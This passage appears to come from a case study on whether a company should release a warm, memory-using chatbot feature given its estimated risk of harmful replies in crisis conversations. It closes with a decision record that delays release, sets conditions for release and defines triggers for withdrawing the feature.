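| Redesign, then release with the detector | 0.1–8 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 95 |

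### When the answer changes

Only the redesigned version with the detector stays acceptable up to the pessimistic estimate of 1 in 100, though only narrowly when w = 3. Open release is acceptable only near the optimistic end.

If the serious benefit were ten times as large, the current version with the detector would also pass at a risk of 1 in 100. If it were ten times smaller, even the redesigned version would fail at that risk, and the company should block the feature. To pass, the redesigned version needs to provide a serious benefit of at least 315 healthy years annually, or 945 if w = 3. The company should also block the feature if the redesign doesn't reduce harmful replies and the detector can't work during a conversation.

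The most important value judgement is leaving out convenience. Someone who agreed with Norcross about adding up small benefits would count it. Then, even at the pessimistic end, open release would need to give each user only the equivalent of 33 minutes of healthy life a year to break even. A chatbot that saves people from repeating themselves might well be worth that much.

The company could also release the feature now with the detector and install the redesign when it is ready. Over the three months, users would gain about 250 healthy years of serious benefit and lose between 8 and 780. With w = 1, waiting is better only if the risk per harmful reply is above 1 in 315. A company with good evidence that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 could reasonably release at once. Delay seems better here because this company has no such evidence and because, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, a product is hard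 to withdraw once users are attached to it.

### Could the feature save lives?

A warm chatbot might keep someone talking until the worst of a crisis had passed, or remember what helped last time. The company's users have 39 million crisis conversations a year. Under open release, the feature would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it saved one life in every 50,000 of these conversations under the pessimistic estimate of harm, or one in every 5 million under the optimistic estimate. Both rates are possible. If the feature did save lives, the detector would take it away from the people it helped most.

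Existing trials can't answer this question. The trial in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* dealt with students' well-being, and Kuta and colleagues began with only 185 people. A trial able to detect a 1.7 per cent change in suicide deaths would need more participants than the company has users.

A trial limited to people in crisis could be much smaller. Once the redesigned version had passed its safety tests, the company could ask users, while they were well, for permission to link their accounts to hospital records. If they later had a crisis, the company would randomly leave the feature on or switch it off. Suppose 1 per cent of those without the feature needed hospital care for a suicide attempt within three months. If the feature reduced that to 0.9 per cent, a trial with about 148,000 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 750,000 people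 in crisis each week, the company could find enough participants even if few agreed. An independent board would need the power to stop the trial early.

Until there is such a trial, the company should count the protective effect as zero. The estimate of deaths is also partly guesswork, but the company has at least measured the increase in harmful replies.

### The decision record

The tests have to be large enough to show whether the redesign worked. By the standard formula, distinguishing a rate of 1.2 per 1,000 from 1 per 1,000 takes about 430,000 simulated conversations with each version. Software would have to grade them, and if it wrongly flagged one good reply in 1,000, the current chatbot's apparent rate would double. Clinicians should therefore check every flagged reply, perhaps about 900 per version.

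After release, the company could use a slower, more thorough model to search finished conversations for crises that the detector missed. If 1.2 per 1,000 of these missed conversations contain a seriously harmful reply, a sample of 20,000 should contain about 24 such replies. Suppose the company checks one sample a month and withdraws the feature if it finds 40 or more. If the rate stays at 1.2 per 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in a year is about 2 per cent. If the rate returns to 3 per 1,000, a sample should contain about 60, and the company would almost certainly notice.

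The company also plans to offer users a trusted-contact feature, as ChatGPT does. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone in crisis may find ChatGPT's version hard to set up, so it makes sense to offer the feature before a crisis.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision, 7 December 2026 | Delay the feature for three months and redesign it. Don't release the current version, even with the detector. |
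| Estimated harm | 8–780 added deaths a year under open release, 1–78 with the detector, and 0.1–8 with the redesign and the detector. All three ranges rest on a guess about how often a harmful reply leads to a death. |
| Value judgements | Convenience can't justify a risk of death to other people. Harm to the worst-off counts three times. The benefits must exceed the harm even at the pessimistic end. |
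| Other options rejected | A warning would protect too few people in crisis. An adults-only limit would reduce the benefits as much as the harm. |
| Conditions for release | In 430,000 simulated crisis conversations with each version, the 95 per cent upper bound on the increase in seriously harmful replies is no more than 0.2 per 1,000. The detector catches at least 90 per cent of crises before the chatbot replies, and wrongly flags no more than 1 per cent of other users. Trials among the people most likely to benefit support an estimate of at least 1,000 healthy years a year. An outside reviewer confirms all these results. |
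| Terms of release | A random 10 per cent of adults get the feature for the first three months. Minors don't get it, because their consent counts for less and some states restrict chatbot memory for them. The chatbot offers each user a trusted contact when it introduces the feature. |
| Withdrawal trigger | The company turns the feature off within 24 hours if a monthly sample of 20,000 missed crisis conversations contains 40 or more seriously harmful replies, if the detector misses more than 15 per cent of crises in a month, or if three confirmed cases of severe harm involve the same fault. |
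| Disagreement | The product team would release now with the detector, because it believes that fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful replies lead to a death. The company will reconsider early if the team finds evidence for this. |
| Review date | 8 March 2027. If the redesign hasn't met the conditions, the company may extend the delay once, to 7 June 2027, and must then abandon the feature. If it releases the feature, it reviews the decision again after 90 days. |
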